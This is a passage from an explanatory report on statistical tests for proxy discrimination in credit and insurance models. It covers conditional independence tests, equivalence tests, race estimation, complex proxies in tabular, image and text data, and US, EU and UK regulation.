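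This rule does limit the error of dropping harmless features. If a feature is independent of S given a particular subset, SeqSel can drop it only if the test with that subset wrongly rejects independence, which should happen at most 5% of the time at a 0.05 threshold. Trying more subsets cannot raise this rate, but it can raise the chance of keeping a proxy.

Tests that condition on the most variables often have the least power, so a developer could help a proxy pass by declaring more variables admissible, even irrelevant ones. To prevent this, the developer could estimate the power for each subset beforehand and ignore any pass from a test with too little power.

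SeqSel's second phase has a similar problem because it holds fixed every feature kept in the first phase, and there may be hundreds. If this leaves the test with little power, a proxy that failed the first phase can pass the second.

### Equivalence tests

An *equivalence test* reverses the usual null hypothesis. Its null is that the link is at least as large as a chosen tolerance, and the analyst keeps a feature only if the data show that the link is smaller. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) proposes this kind of reversal for learning causal graphs. The usual method removes a connection between two variables whenever a test fails to detect it, and the paper argues that algorithms should instead control the probability of removing a connection wrongly. Analysts who keep a feature because a test detected no link are relying on the same reasoning as the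 usual method.

Suppose the lender will tolerate a gap of less than five percentage points between groups, averaged over income bands. It calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and keeps the feature only if the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. This procedure keeps a feature with a true gap of five points or more at most about 5% of the time. The table applies both kinds of test to car ownership and the neighbourhood flag, with income held fixed:

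| Feature | Records | Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Usual test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ownership | 2,000 | 0 | −3.5 to 3.5 | Keep | Keep |
| Car ownership | 200 | 0 | −11.0 to 11.0 | Keep | Drop |
| Neighbourhood flag | 2,000 | 10 | 6.2 to 13.8 | Drop | Drop |
| Neighbourhood flag | 200 | 10 | −1.9 to 21.9 | Keep | Drop |

The two tests lead to the same decisions with 2,000 records, but with 200 the usual test keeps both features and the equivalence test drops both, because there are too few records to tell a harmless feature from a proxy. An analyst could instead report insufficient information, the third verdict in Huang and Hooker's protocol, whenever the interval includes values both inside and outside the tolerance.

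Equivalence tests need large samples to be useful. Suppose a feature has a rate of 50% in both groups and the test conditions on no other variables. With a five-point tolerance, a lender needs about 3,400 records for the feature to have an 80% chance of passing if the groups are the same size, and about 18,000 if one group is 5% of the sample. A lender with less data would have to drop many harmless features and would probably lose some accuracy. But it would then have a reason to collect more data, whereas under the usual test a smaller sample makes it easier to keep a profitable proxy.

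The result also depends on how the analyst measures the link. The reversed flag has an average gap close to zero, so it could pass this equivalence test. Requiring a small gap in every income band would prevent that, but would take more records. The analyst also has to choose the tolerance, which statistics alone cannot determine.

### Estimating the protected attribute

Lenders often don't know their customers' race, so they estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. A variant also uses first names.

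Sharma shows how errors in these estimates can hide a proxy. Suppose 95% of the people with some value of a feature belong to a group. If the estimated probability averages 0.9 for members and 0.1 for non-members, the group's share will appear to be:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A test that flags shares of 95% or more would therefore miss this feature. If the estimates are right on average for the whole population, they move every share towards the group's overall share, so proxies look weaker than they are. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold with the same calculation, here to 86%. Measuring the two averages requires a sample of people whose group is known, and the correction assumes that these averages are the same for every value of the feature.

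Sorting people into groups by their estimated race also reduces the power of an independence test. Suppose the groups are equal in size and the estimates put 90% of each group in the right one. A true five-point gap between the groups then appears as four points, and detecting it takes about 4,900 records instead of 3,100. The loss is much greater for a small group. If members are 5% of the population and the estimates misclassify 10% of members and 10% of non-members, only about a third of the people labelled as members are members. The five-point gap then appears as about 1.6 points, and detecting it takes about 65,000 records instead of 16,500. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated to the feature.

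Estimating people's groups causes problems for correcting predictions as well as for testing features. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) study how to satisfy demographic parity when the protected attribute is unavailable at prediction time. They report that a common approach, guessing each person's group and applying that group's correction, generally fails. In their illustration, it left a gap between the groups' predictions. Their method instead uses the probability that a person belongs to each group, and it aligned the two groups' predictions.

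Estimated race is particularly misleading when the feature being tested was used to make the estimate. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two postcodes. Census data show that a minority group makes up 90% of residents in one postcode and 10% in the other, but it makes up half of the lender's applicants from each, so postcode is independent of group among applicants. If the lender estimates group from postcode alone using the census data, the estimated probability of belonging to the minority will be 0.9 for applicants from one postcode and 0.1 for those from the other. Postcode will then look like a strong proxy because of the difference between residents, even though there is no such difference between applicants.

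BISG also uses surnames, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sharma warns that the method's assumption fails whenever the feature overlaps with the information used to make the estimate. It can also fail for features that depend on where someone lives, such as house value or distance to a branch. To test these features, a lender could estimate race from surnames alone, though the estimates would be less accurate and their errors might still vary by place. Where the law allows, a more reliable option is to ask a random sample of customers for their race, using the sample-size formula to decide how many. If some customers decline to answer, the lender would also need to check whether those who answered differ from the rest.

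## Can features that pass one at a time reveal the attribute together?

Even with unlimited data and error-free tests, SeqSel would judge each feature separately. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a *simple proxy*, a single feature linked to the protected attribute, from a *complex proxy*, a set of features that reveals the attribute when used together. Its example is a boys' school that became co-educational. Suppose 200 of a lender's customers went there, 60 before the change and 140 after, and half of the later group are women. Then 65% of the 200 are men, a modest imbalance. But every former pupil old enough to have left before the change is a man.

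### Two coins

In the extreme case, separate tests find nothing at all. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent fair coin flips, and S is 1 when they differ:

| X₁ | X₂ | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

Half of the people with X₁ = 1 have S = 1, and so do half of the people with X₁ = 0. X₁ is therefore independent of S, as is X₂. But S is the *exclusive or* (XOR) of X₁ and X₂, so anyone who knows both can work out S without error. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) includes a short proof that any two of the three variables are independent.

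A crude form of encryption would produce this pattern in a real database. One column could store each person's sex, reversed for a random half of the people, and another could record whose entries were reversed, so that a person's sex could be recovered from the two columns together but not from either alone.

Testing features in pairs would catch this case but miss others. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* describes a variable that usually records whether the number of heads among three coins is odd. No single coin or pair of coins carries any information about it, but all three together predict it correctly 90% of the time. An analyst with 100 features would have to test 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to rule out such patterns. Weerts and colleagues warn that searching so many combinations is likely to turn up apparent proxies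 by chance.

### The step that fails in SeqSel's proof

SeqSel tests features individually, but its fairness proof needs the whole set of kept features to be independent of S. Galhotra and colleagues bridge this gap with the *composition* property:

If X₁ ⊥ S | Z and X₂ ⊥ S | Z, then (X₁, X₂) ⊥ S | Z

The coin example shows that composition doesn't hold for every probability distribution, but it does hold under faithfulness, because independence then means that no open path in the causal graph connects the variables. Any path from S to the pair must end at X₁ or X₂, so if neither has an open path from S, the pair doesn't either. In the encryption example, the graph is S → X₂ ← X₁. This violates faithfulness because S and X₂ are independent even though an arrow joins them.

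GrpSel would also wrongly keep both coins. It would find that the pair depends on S, split it, and keep each coin because it passes alone. Under faithfulness, a group cannot fail if all its members truly pass, so a developer could log a warning whenever a group fails but each member passes alone. The warning might mean that the features reveal S only together, or that the individual tests lacked the power to detect an ordinary proxy. Both are equally good reasons to look again.

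Exact XOR patterns are probably rare. *On Explaining Confounding Bias* (2022) takes this view, partly because feature selection methods that ignore such patterns work well in practice. That evidence is indirect, since a method can predict an outcome well without finding every combination of columns that reveals race.

Small samples can hide a feature's individual link even when faithfulness holds. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery* simulates a variable that is usually 1 when exactly one of three coins is heads. Each coin is clearly linked to the variable, which is 1 for 30% of records where that coin is heads and 50% where it is tails. With 100 records, a standard algorithm that adds variables one at a time recovered 28% of the correct variables, while an algorithm that could consider two further variables at once recovered all of them. With 1,000 records, both algorithms recovered all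 of them. In other small-sample experiments, the algorithms also reported links that did not exist.

### A thousand weak features

Many features with weak links to the attribute can also reveal it together, even when faithfulness holds. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes/no features, such as whether a person visited a particular website. Each is present for 52% of group A and 48% of group B, and the features are independent within each group. The analyst has 500 records from each group.

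The difference between two sample rates has a standard error of about √(2 × 0.25 / 500), or 3.2 percentage points. The true gap of four points is only 1.27 standard errors, so a test at the 5% level detects it about 24% of the time. On average, about 755 of the 1,000 features pass even though they are all proxies.

We can measure how much the 755 features reveal together by how well an ideal classifier, one that knows the true rates, can tell the groups apart. Every feature is equally strong evidence for group A, so the classifier only has to count how many each person has. Members of group A have 393 on average, and those of group B have 362. Within each group, the count has a standard deviation of √(755 × 0.52 × 0.48), or 13.7.

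The measure that Ceccon and colleagues used, the probability that a random member of group A scores higher than a random member of group B, is called the *AUC*, or area under the curve. The curve plots the share of group A that scores above a threshold against the share of group B that does, for every possible threshold. For two bell-shaped distributions, the area is:

AUC = Φ[(mean in A − mean in B) / √(variance in A + variance in B)] = Φ(30.2 / 19.4) = Φ(1.56) ≈ 0.94

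Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. With an AUC of 0.94, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would put about 86% of people in the right group. The same calculation for other numbers of features gives:

| Features used | Gap between average counts | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.71 |
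| 755 | 30.2 | 13.7 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 15.8 | 0.96 |

Testing and dropping features therefore lowers the AUC only from 0.96 to 0.94. With 5,000 records per group, the tests would detect 98% of the proxies. The remaining 20 or so would give an AUC of about 0.60, but the developer would have discarded nearly the whole dataset.

The result depends heavily on the features being independent within each group. If some other trait, such as time spent online, made people with one feature slightly more likely to have the others, the features would partly repeat the same information. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair would reduce the AUC of the 755 features to about 0.70. Real datasets will differ in how correlated their features are, so a developer has to measure how much the features reveal jointly.

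### Predicting the attribute from everything that passed

The natural check is to train a classifier to predict S from all the features that passed, then compute its AUC on new records. The check should leave out features that SeqSel kept in its second phase, such as the title Mr or Ms, because they could reveal S on their own.

A high AUC on enough new records is good evidence that the features jointly reveal S. A low AUC is harder to interpret because another classifier might do better. For the two coins, a decision tree that splits on both reaches an AUC of 1, while a logistic regression that only adds up weighted features stays at 0.5. For the 755 weak features, linear classifiers do better. A tree limited to five splits per person uses at most five features for each, so it can reach an AUC of at most about 0.55. A linear classifier that estimates each feature's weight separately from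 1,000 new records would reach about 0.89. Linear discriminant analysis, which also has to estimate how the features vary together, would reach only about 0.73 with the same data.

Weerts and colleagues suggest checking with the same type of model that the developer will deploy, so that the check can find the same kinds of relationship. This is sensible but may not be enough if, for example, a lender knows race for 1,000 customers and repayment for a million. The deployed model could learn subtle patterns that track race, while a race classifier of the same type would have too few examples to find them. Trying several types of classifier and reporting the highest AUC on new records is more cautious, though the highest of several AUCs will be slightly inflated by chance.

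The AUC can also stay near 0.5 when the features reveal S almost perfectly for a small group of people. In one of Sharma's simulations, members of a protected group made up 20% of the population but 92% of the people with a certain rare value. Only 1% of people had that value, so the AUC was 0.51. The AUC also varies from sample to sample. With 100 people from each group in the test data, a classifier whose scores are unrelated to S would have an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of samples.

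If the developer keeps admissible variables, the check should be replaced with a conditional version, which measures how much the other features improve the prediction of group when added to the admissible ones. In the earlier car ownership example, income alone predicts group with an AUC of 0.65, which is acceptable if income is admissible. Adding car ownership leaves the AUC at 0.65, and adding the neighbourhood flag raises it only to 0.67, despite the ten-point gap within each income band.

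*Log loss* is a better measure for this comparison. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to each person's true group. For ideal classifiers, adding the other features lowers log loss by the conditional mutual information between those features and S given the admissible variables. For the flag, this reduction is about 0.005.

A conditional check can also give a false positive if one of the admissible variables is a collider. A developer who sees S become more predictable should rule this out before attributing the increase to the features.

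When the check finds a complex proxy, it does not show which features to drop. Galhotra and colleagues' comparison method, which removed the strongest predictors of S, would have little basis for choosing among the 755 features, because they all predict S equally well. Reducing the AUC to 0.60 would mean keeping only 20 of them, and any 20 would work equally well. Sharma's test covers only single features. He argues that if creditworthiness differs between groups, complex proxies may be essential for predicting it, and he leaves them to separate checks for unequal outcomes.

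### Images

An image is an extreme case of many weak features. A single pixel reveals almost nothing about the person, and its meaning changes from one picture to the next. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays and 0.81 for mammograms.

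They then looked for a simple proxy that could explain this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Removing any one of nine equal patches from a chest X-ray made little difference, and in most cases a single patch was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. When they covered the regions the network appeared to rely on most, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. A developer could therefore delete large parts of these images without removing the information about race.

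Photographs have the same problem. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to predict whether the person in a photograph was labelled male or female. The table gives the AUC on COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes:

| What the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.93 |
| Outline of the person, with no background | 0.75 |
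| Background, with a rectangle covering the person | 0.71 |
| Average amounts of red, green and blue | 0.58 |

Average colour may help reveal gender because many of the photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of the photographs of women are close-ups. Meister and colleagues also examined a method that trains a network to obscure gender in images. About 77% of the information it removed came from the scene, not the person. They call full removal "largely infeasible", partly because a model may need the same objects for its real task.

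More recent studies also detected the information, but their results depended heavily on the method. Ceccon and colleagues (2025) predicted sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.998. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) applied 13 detection methods to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network computes to summarise an image. Among chest X-rays of patients with similar diagnoses, an average of 6.6 methods detected sex and 6.3 detected race. Excluding three methods that flagged everything, the averages were 3.6 and 3.3 out of ten, so a developer who relied on one method could easily have found nothing.

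*Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the language models it evaluated did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex from a hand X-ray, and took this as a sign that their fracture diagnoses did not rely on sex. But a model that cannot identify a patient's sex when asked may still respond to features correlated with sex, and a classifier trained to predict sex from the X-rays might detect those features.

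Successfully predicting the attribute also does not show that the deployed model uses the information. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026) points out that fairness research on medical images has often assumed that it does, with little direct evidence. Weerts and colleagues explain why it is hard to check whether a model uses such information in images of faces. A map of the pixels that most affect a prediction cannot show whether they matter because of skin colour or something else. Answering that would require images that differ only in skin colour.

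### Free text and language models

Text can reveal a protected attribute through its subject, vocabulary and grammar, even if no single word is a strong clue. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* (2026) looked for traces of race in pathology reports, which describe tissue and do not state the patient's race. The features that best predicted a cancer's location overlapped little with those that best predicted race. Deleting the overlapping features changed an accuracy score for the three largest racial groups by at most 1.1 percentage points. This is reassuring about accuracy, but it doesn't show that the deletion removed the information about race, because many weaker features could still reveal it together. Training a new race classifier on the remaining features would check this more directly.

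*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that fairness through unawareness is impossible for general-purpose language models because they are designed to learn from huge collections of text in which protected attributes appear throughout. Its example is a sentence explaining that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" leaves the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" hides her origin but also removes the hint that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

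Subtler clues are harder to find and remove. Anthis and colleagues note that people of lower status in a group tend to use first-person pronouns more often, and that Spanish and German have gendered nouns. If nationality is a protected attribute, the language a person writes in is a clue. Language models are good at combining such clues, and can guess personal characteristics from people's posts on Reddit. Developers also publish too little about their training data for outsiders to confirm that they have removed an attribute from it.

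SeqSel would have nothing definite to test in such a model, because the features, protected attribute, outcome and admissible variables all change with each use. A lender that uses a language model only to read loan applications could at least define these variables and check how well a classifier predicts race from the text.

Sharma proposes going further by running such a classifier on each input and rewriting any text that reveals the applicant's group, for example by changing its dialect to standard English. One reason to try this is that earlier research found that language models assigned worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. But Sharma did not test the proposal, and notes that researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves meaning. If it changed the meaning of what an applicant wrote, the applicant could be denied a loan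 as a result.

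## How strong a link makes a feature a proxy, for lenders and for regulators?

Most facts about people have at least a slight link to race, sex or age. A lender that dropped every feature with any such link would have almost nothing left to predict repayment from, so it has to decide how strong a link it will tolerate. The p-value from an independence test isn't enough to make this decision, because it measures the evidence that a link exists, which can be very strong even when the link is very weak.

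### Why a p-value cannot set the cut-off

Suppose 50.5% of group A and 50% of group B pay their phone bill by direct debit. In a sample of 1,000 people from each group with exactly these rates, the p-value is about 0.8 and the feature passes the test. With a million people from each group, the same half-point gap gives a p-value below one in 100 billion. A lender with that many records would reject any feature whose rates differed by more than about 0.14 percentage points in its data. Lowering the p-value threshold from 0.05 to one in a million would raise that limit only to 0.35 points.

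The same feature could therefore count as a proxy at a large bank and as harmless at a small one with similar customers. Huang and Hooker raise this objection to significance tests in audits, since a pricing system will fail the test if the sample is large enough, even when its disparities are well within the regulator's tolerance. Equivalence tests avoid the problem, but the analyst still has to choose a tolerance and a way to measure the link's strength.

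### Averages over the whole population

Sharma compares five measures that researchers have proposed for screening features:

- *Correlation* measures how closely the feature and group membership follow a straight line. Ignoring its sign, it runs from 0 to 1.
- *Mutual information* is conditional mutual information with nothing held fixed.
- *Cramér's V* rescales the chi-squared statistic so that it doesn't grow with the number of records, n. For two groups, V = √(χ² / n), which runs from 0 to 1.
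- *AUC* here ranks people by the feature's own value instead of a classifier's score.
- *Distance correlation* compares how far apart pairs of people are in the feature with how far apart they are in group membership. It runs from 0 to 1, and its true value is zero only if the two are independent.

Car ownership differed by 12 percentage points between the groups. Its correlation, Cramér's V and distance correlation with group membership are all 0.12. These three measures always match when the feature has two values and there are two groups. The AUC is 0.56 and the mutual information is 0.007.

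More records make these estimates more precise without making them larger. But none of the measures has a natural cut-off, and the scale of mutual information depends on the group's size. A feature that identified every member exactly would score 0.50 for a group that makes up 20% of the population, but only 0.13 for one that makes up 3%.

### The most revealing value

All five measures average over the population, so they can be low for a feature that identifies a few people almost perfectly. Sharma's alternative, the *distributional proxy test*, looks for the value or range of values where the group is most concentrated. A feature fails if, for any region R of its values:

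P(S = 1 | X in R) ≥ T

Here S = 1 means membership of the group. For a categorical feature, each category is a region. For a numerical one, the analyst can sort people by value and split them into, say, ten equal parts. The number of regions affects the highest share of members found in any of them. With a single region, it is the group's share of the population, and with one region per person, it is always 100%. A small cluster of members can also go unnoticed if a boundary between two regions splits it.

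A fixed threshold, such as 95%, would treat groups unequally. If a group makes up half the population, a region has to multiply the odds of membership by 19 to reach 95%. For a group that makes up 3%, it would have to multiply them by about 614. Sharma instead fixes the multiplier, called the *Bayes factor* (B), and works out the threshold from the group's share of the population (π):

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

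This follows from Bayes' rule, by which the odds of membership in a region are B times the odds in the whole population, π / (1 − π). The formula converts the region's odds into a share.

| Group's share of the population | Threshold when B = 3 | Threshold when B = 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.5% | 37.0% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 82.6% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| 80% | 92.3% | 98.7% |

Sharma compared the measures on 10,000 simulated records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. In one feature, the share of members rose steadily with the feature's value. In another, members were concentrated in a range of values near the middle that held a tenth of the population. The third was a yes/no feature that only 1% of people had. The table shows average results when being in the most revealing region multiplied the odds of membership by 40, so that about 91% of the people in it were members.

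| Measure | Steady rise | Pocket | Rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest share of members in any region | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.263 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| Cramér's V | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Correlation | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Distance correlation | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

With B set at 19, the threshold is 0.826, so all three features fail the new test. Mutual information and Cramér's V detect the pocket, but correlation and AUC barely do, because membership rises and then falls as the feature increases. The AUC would have been about 0.72 and detected the pocket if the simulation had scored people by the share of members in their region instead of by the feature's raw value.

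All five averages are low for the rare value, which accurately describes the population, since only about 5% of the group's members have that value. An average is more useful than the highest share for judging how much a feature could shift decisions across a whole group, but less useful for finding individuals whose membership a model could infer.

The new test also misses some borderline cases. When the true multiplier was exactly 19, the average results were 0.81, 0.78 and 0.74, all below the threshold.

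### Large groups and the choice of B

The two approaches can rank features very differently, as results on the Adult census data show. Of the 242 people who worked as private household servants, 94.2% were women, which is above the 90.4% threshold for women. Occupation therefore fails, although the correlation between this job and sex is only 0.09. Of the 22,379 people living with a civilian spouse, 88.9% were men, which is below the 97.5% threshold for men. Marital status therefore passes, even though it has a correlation of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.73. A model that used marital status could treat men and women differently on a far larger scale than one that used the household job.

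When a group is small, a feature can fail the test even if most people with the revealing value are outside the group. For example, people whose recorded race was "other" made up 0.8% of the data but 20% of those born in the Dominican Republic, which is enough for country of birth to fail.

The choice of B can also reverse a result. Using B = 3 on Californian census records, Sharma found that education was a proxy for a racial group that made up 11.7% of the population. Even by a cautious estimate, the group made up 29% of people without a high-school diploma, just above the threshold of 28%. With B = 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would not have counted as a proxy.

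Sharma leaves B to the lender and suggests calibrating it against features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This is practical but somewhat circular, because a lender that starts from its current features will tend to choose a B that lets those features pass. A high B also leaves more room for complex proxies. If three features are independent within each group and each multiplies the odds of membership by 3, each passes at B = 19, but together they multiply the odds by 27.

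Sharma's employer, Upstart, funded the research, as the paper discloses, and is seeking patents on the methods. A lender benefits from a test that lets it keep more features, so the lenient treatment of large groups and the free choice of B deserve particular scrutiny.

### A test with no conditioning set

The distributional proxy test doesn't condition on any other variables, so it can't account for whether income or another admissible variable explains a feature's link to the group. Reviewers have to make any exceptions themselves, as they already do for credit scores. The advantage is that a developer can't make a proxy pass by adding variables to the conditioning set, and conditioning on a collider can't create a false alarm.

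Like any test with an empty conditioning set, however, it would pass the job advertisement shown only to high-scoring men and low-scoring women.

An analyst could add a conditioning set by calculating the Bayes factor separately within each income band. Overall, car owners are 1.23 times as common in group A as in group B, but within each income band the ratio is exactly 1. For the neighbourhood flag, the overall ratio is 1.44, and it falls to 1.2 in the high-income band and 1.33 in the low-income band. Income therefore explains all of the link between car ownership and group, but only part of the link between the neighbourhood flag and group. B = 19 is loose enough that both features would pass with or without conditioning on income, as would income itself.

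Ferrara and colleagues propose an effect size for rankings that controls for task-relevant features. It is the distance correlation between the ranking and the protected attribute, calculated after removing whatever those features predict about each. Its true value is zero when the ranking and the attribute are conditionally independent given those features. But they warn that scores from different datasets are not comparable, so a regulator could not set one cut-off, such as 0.1, for every lender. To decide whether a ranking passes, they convert the score into a p-value, which again depends on sample size.

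### How US lenders screen features

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, whether the lender uses the attribute itself or a proxy for it. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately, without a sufficient business justification. Sharma's test is meant to reduce the risk of disparate treatment.

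Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*, to find out what lenders do in practice. Every interviewee at a lender subject to the law described a team responsible for fair lending. These teams review a model's features one by one to prevent disparate treatment. They first ask whether each feature has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and then whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". One former regulator said institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists. Green features have a clear and defensible connection to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and models may not use red ones.

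None of the interviewees quoted in the study describes holding other variables fixed during this review. The question about creditworthiness partly serves as an admissible list, because it lets a lender keep a correlated feature for a stated reason. But a reviewer who accepts income as the reason for a gap has no statistical check on whether income explains it.

Lenders also don't share a cut-off for "highly correlated". One lawyer complained that regulators had given "still no metrics" for testing models, and an engineer said that any reasonable method would do. The interviewees suggest that clear guidance can produce a standard. Estimating race from surnames and addresses became common across the industry after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published a paper on the method.

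Models that carry the most risk, such as those that approve or price loans, also go through a disparate impact review. A common measure is the *adverse impact ratio*, one group's approval rate divided by another's. If the disparity is too large, many lenders search for a less discriminatory model that performs about as well. Most interviewees said their main method was *drop-one analysis*, in which the lender removes one feature at a time, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity shrinks.

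Drop-one analysis measures a feature's effect on decisions, which an independence test doesn't. But it works poorly when features duplicate each other, as in the earlier example of postcode and sales-district code, because the model can use whichever one remains. Several interviewees said the method no longer suits complex models. A few firms instead build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

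Others accept no loss of performance. One interviewee found this inconsistent, because firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. At another lender, the team often skips statistical testing for models that use only credit records and the usual application questions.

Many lenders also keep race and sex data away from the people who build models, because they fear that using it during development would count as disparate treatment. At one firm, modellers whose model failed a disparate impact review were told to change it but could not see the results. Another firm limits how often modellers can run an automatic bias check, since someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic data. SeqSel needs the protected attribute while the developer is choosing features, so at these lenders the compliance team would have to run it.

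Black and colleagues note that they interviewed no one from smaller institutions or state regulators, and that interviewees may have described their employers favourably. The interviews took place before the recent changes to federal rules.

### Insurance rules in New York and Colorado

New York's insurance regulator has issued guidance on the use of outside consumer data and AI in underwriting and pricing. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *What's in NYDFS Guidance on Use of AI in Insurance* (2024), insurers should evaluate how far such data correlates with membership of a protected class. They can use the demographic data they have or infer it by accepted statistical methods. If an insurer finds a correlation, it must consider whether a legitimate business necessity requires the outside data, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024).

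The proxy assessment in these summaries tests whether a feature is correlated with the protected attribute, holding nothing else fixed, and then lets the insurer justify using the feature. This is similar to starting with an empty conditioning set and requiring an argument for each variable added. But an insurer that applies the test literally, using a p-value, will find that almost every feature is correlated with the protected attribute, so the decision will depend mostly on what counts as a business necessity.

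In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule on testing life insurance underwriting. Huang and Hooker interpret its two-step test as a form of conditional demographic parity, because it compares groups after controlling for legitimate risk factors. The draft also sets a tolerance of a 5% gap in price, so an insurer would not fail because of a tiny disparity in a large dataset. They add that neither Colorado's proposal nor New York's specifies the fairness criterion behind its tests. An insurer could therefore satisfy one criterion while its regulator had another in mind.

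### The coefficient-shift test

Huang and Hooker also connect Colorado's draft to the *coefficient-shift test*, which economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor used in 2011 to study statistical profiling. The analyst fits two regressions to the price (P). Both include the suspect feature (X) and the admissible variables (A), but only the second includes the protected attribute:

P = a + bX + cA + error

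P = a′ + b′X + c′A + kS + error

This is the earlier check of training a model with and without S, applied to prices. For ordinary linear regression, the shift in the coefficient on X is exactly:

b − b′ = k × d

Here k is the remaining difference in price between the groups, and d is the coefficient on X in a regression that predicts S from X and A. The shift is therefore zero if the feature has no linear link to the group with A held fixed, or if the group makes no further difference to the price. An independence test checks only the first condition.

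Suppose an insurer studies claims, and people in group A cost it $100 more than people in group B with the same income. Address has no effect on cost. In the first regression, the neighbourhood flag gets a coefficient of about $10, because flagged people are more likely to belong to group A. In the second, it falls to zero, correctly showing that the flag is a pure proxy.

The test can be badly wrong when P is a price set by a formula. Suppose an insurer charges everyone $500 and adds $100 for a flagged address. The flag's coefficient is $100 in both regressions, because group membership adds nothing once the flag is known. The shift is therefore zero, even though the flag is linked to group and raises the average price for group A. No feature can fail the test unless the regression leaves out some of the pricing formula's inputs or gets the formula's shape wrong.

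Huang and Hooker applied the test to their Illinois car insurance data, which gives each insurer's quotes for the same imaginary driver in 923 zip codes. The suspect feature was the average cost of claims in each zip code, and the protected attribute was whether most residents were not white. Both regressions use the same prices, so their coefficients move together, and the shift between them varies much less than it would if they came from separate samples, as the usual standard error formula assumes. Correcting for this made the standard errors 92% smaller on average.

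None of the 34 insurers had a statistically significant shift under the usual formula, and all 34 did under the corrected one. Since the p-value didn't distinguish between insurers under either formula, the verdicts depended on a second requirement, that the coefficient change by more than 10%. Sixteen insurers exceeded this threshold, with shifts of 10.2% to 22.2%, while one with a shift of 9.3% did not. The researchers describe the 10% cut-off as their own judgement and say auditors should set it in advance.

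The choice of which feature to test is also open to dispute. Huang and Hooker here test average claims cost as a possible proxy, but it is also the main risk factor they hold fixed in their test of conditional demographic parity. Higher claims costs in a zip code are a plausible reason for higher prices there, so a shift could mean that claims cost partly stands in for race, that insurers use other information about zip codes, or both.

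### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. In exceptional cases, providers may process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which could give them the protected attribute that independence tests need. But Article 10 prescribes no test, cut-off or conditioning set, so two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same feature and both claim to have examined their data.

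British law comes slightly closer to requiring a conditioning set. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice can be *indirect discrimination* if it puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act requires comparisons between people whose circumstances are not materially different, which in statistical terms means holding those circumstances fixed. It doesn't list these circumstances, so the parties can argue about which ones to hold fixed.

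The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Act, has recently looked at proxies in LinkedIn's tools for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the commission's AI compliance lead, gives current employer, education and group membership as examples of attributes that look neutral but can steer women towards care or administrative work. Under the British rule, the disadvantage these attributes cause can be unlawful even if the advertiser did not intend to discriminate.

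### The split between US federal and state law

Intention now matters much more under US federal lending rules. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), states that the Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit, does not authorise disparate impact claims. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect on July 21, 2026, and that the agency had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement.

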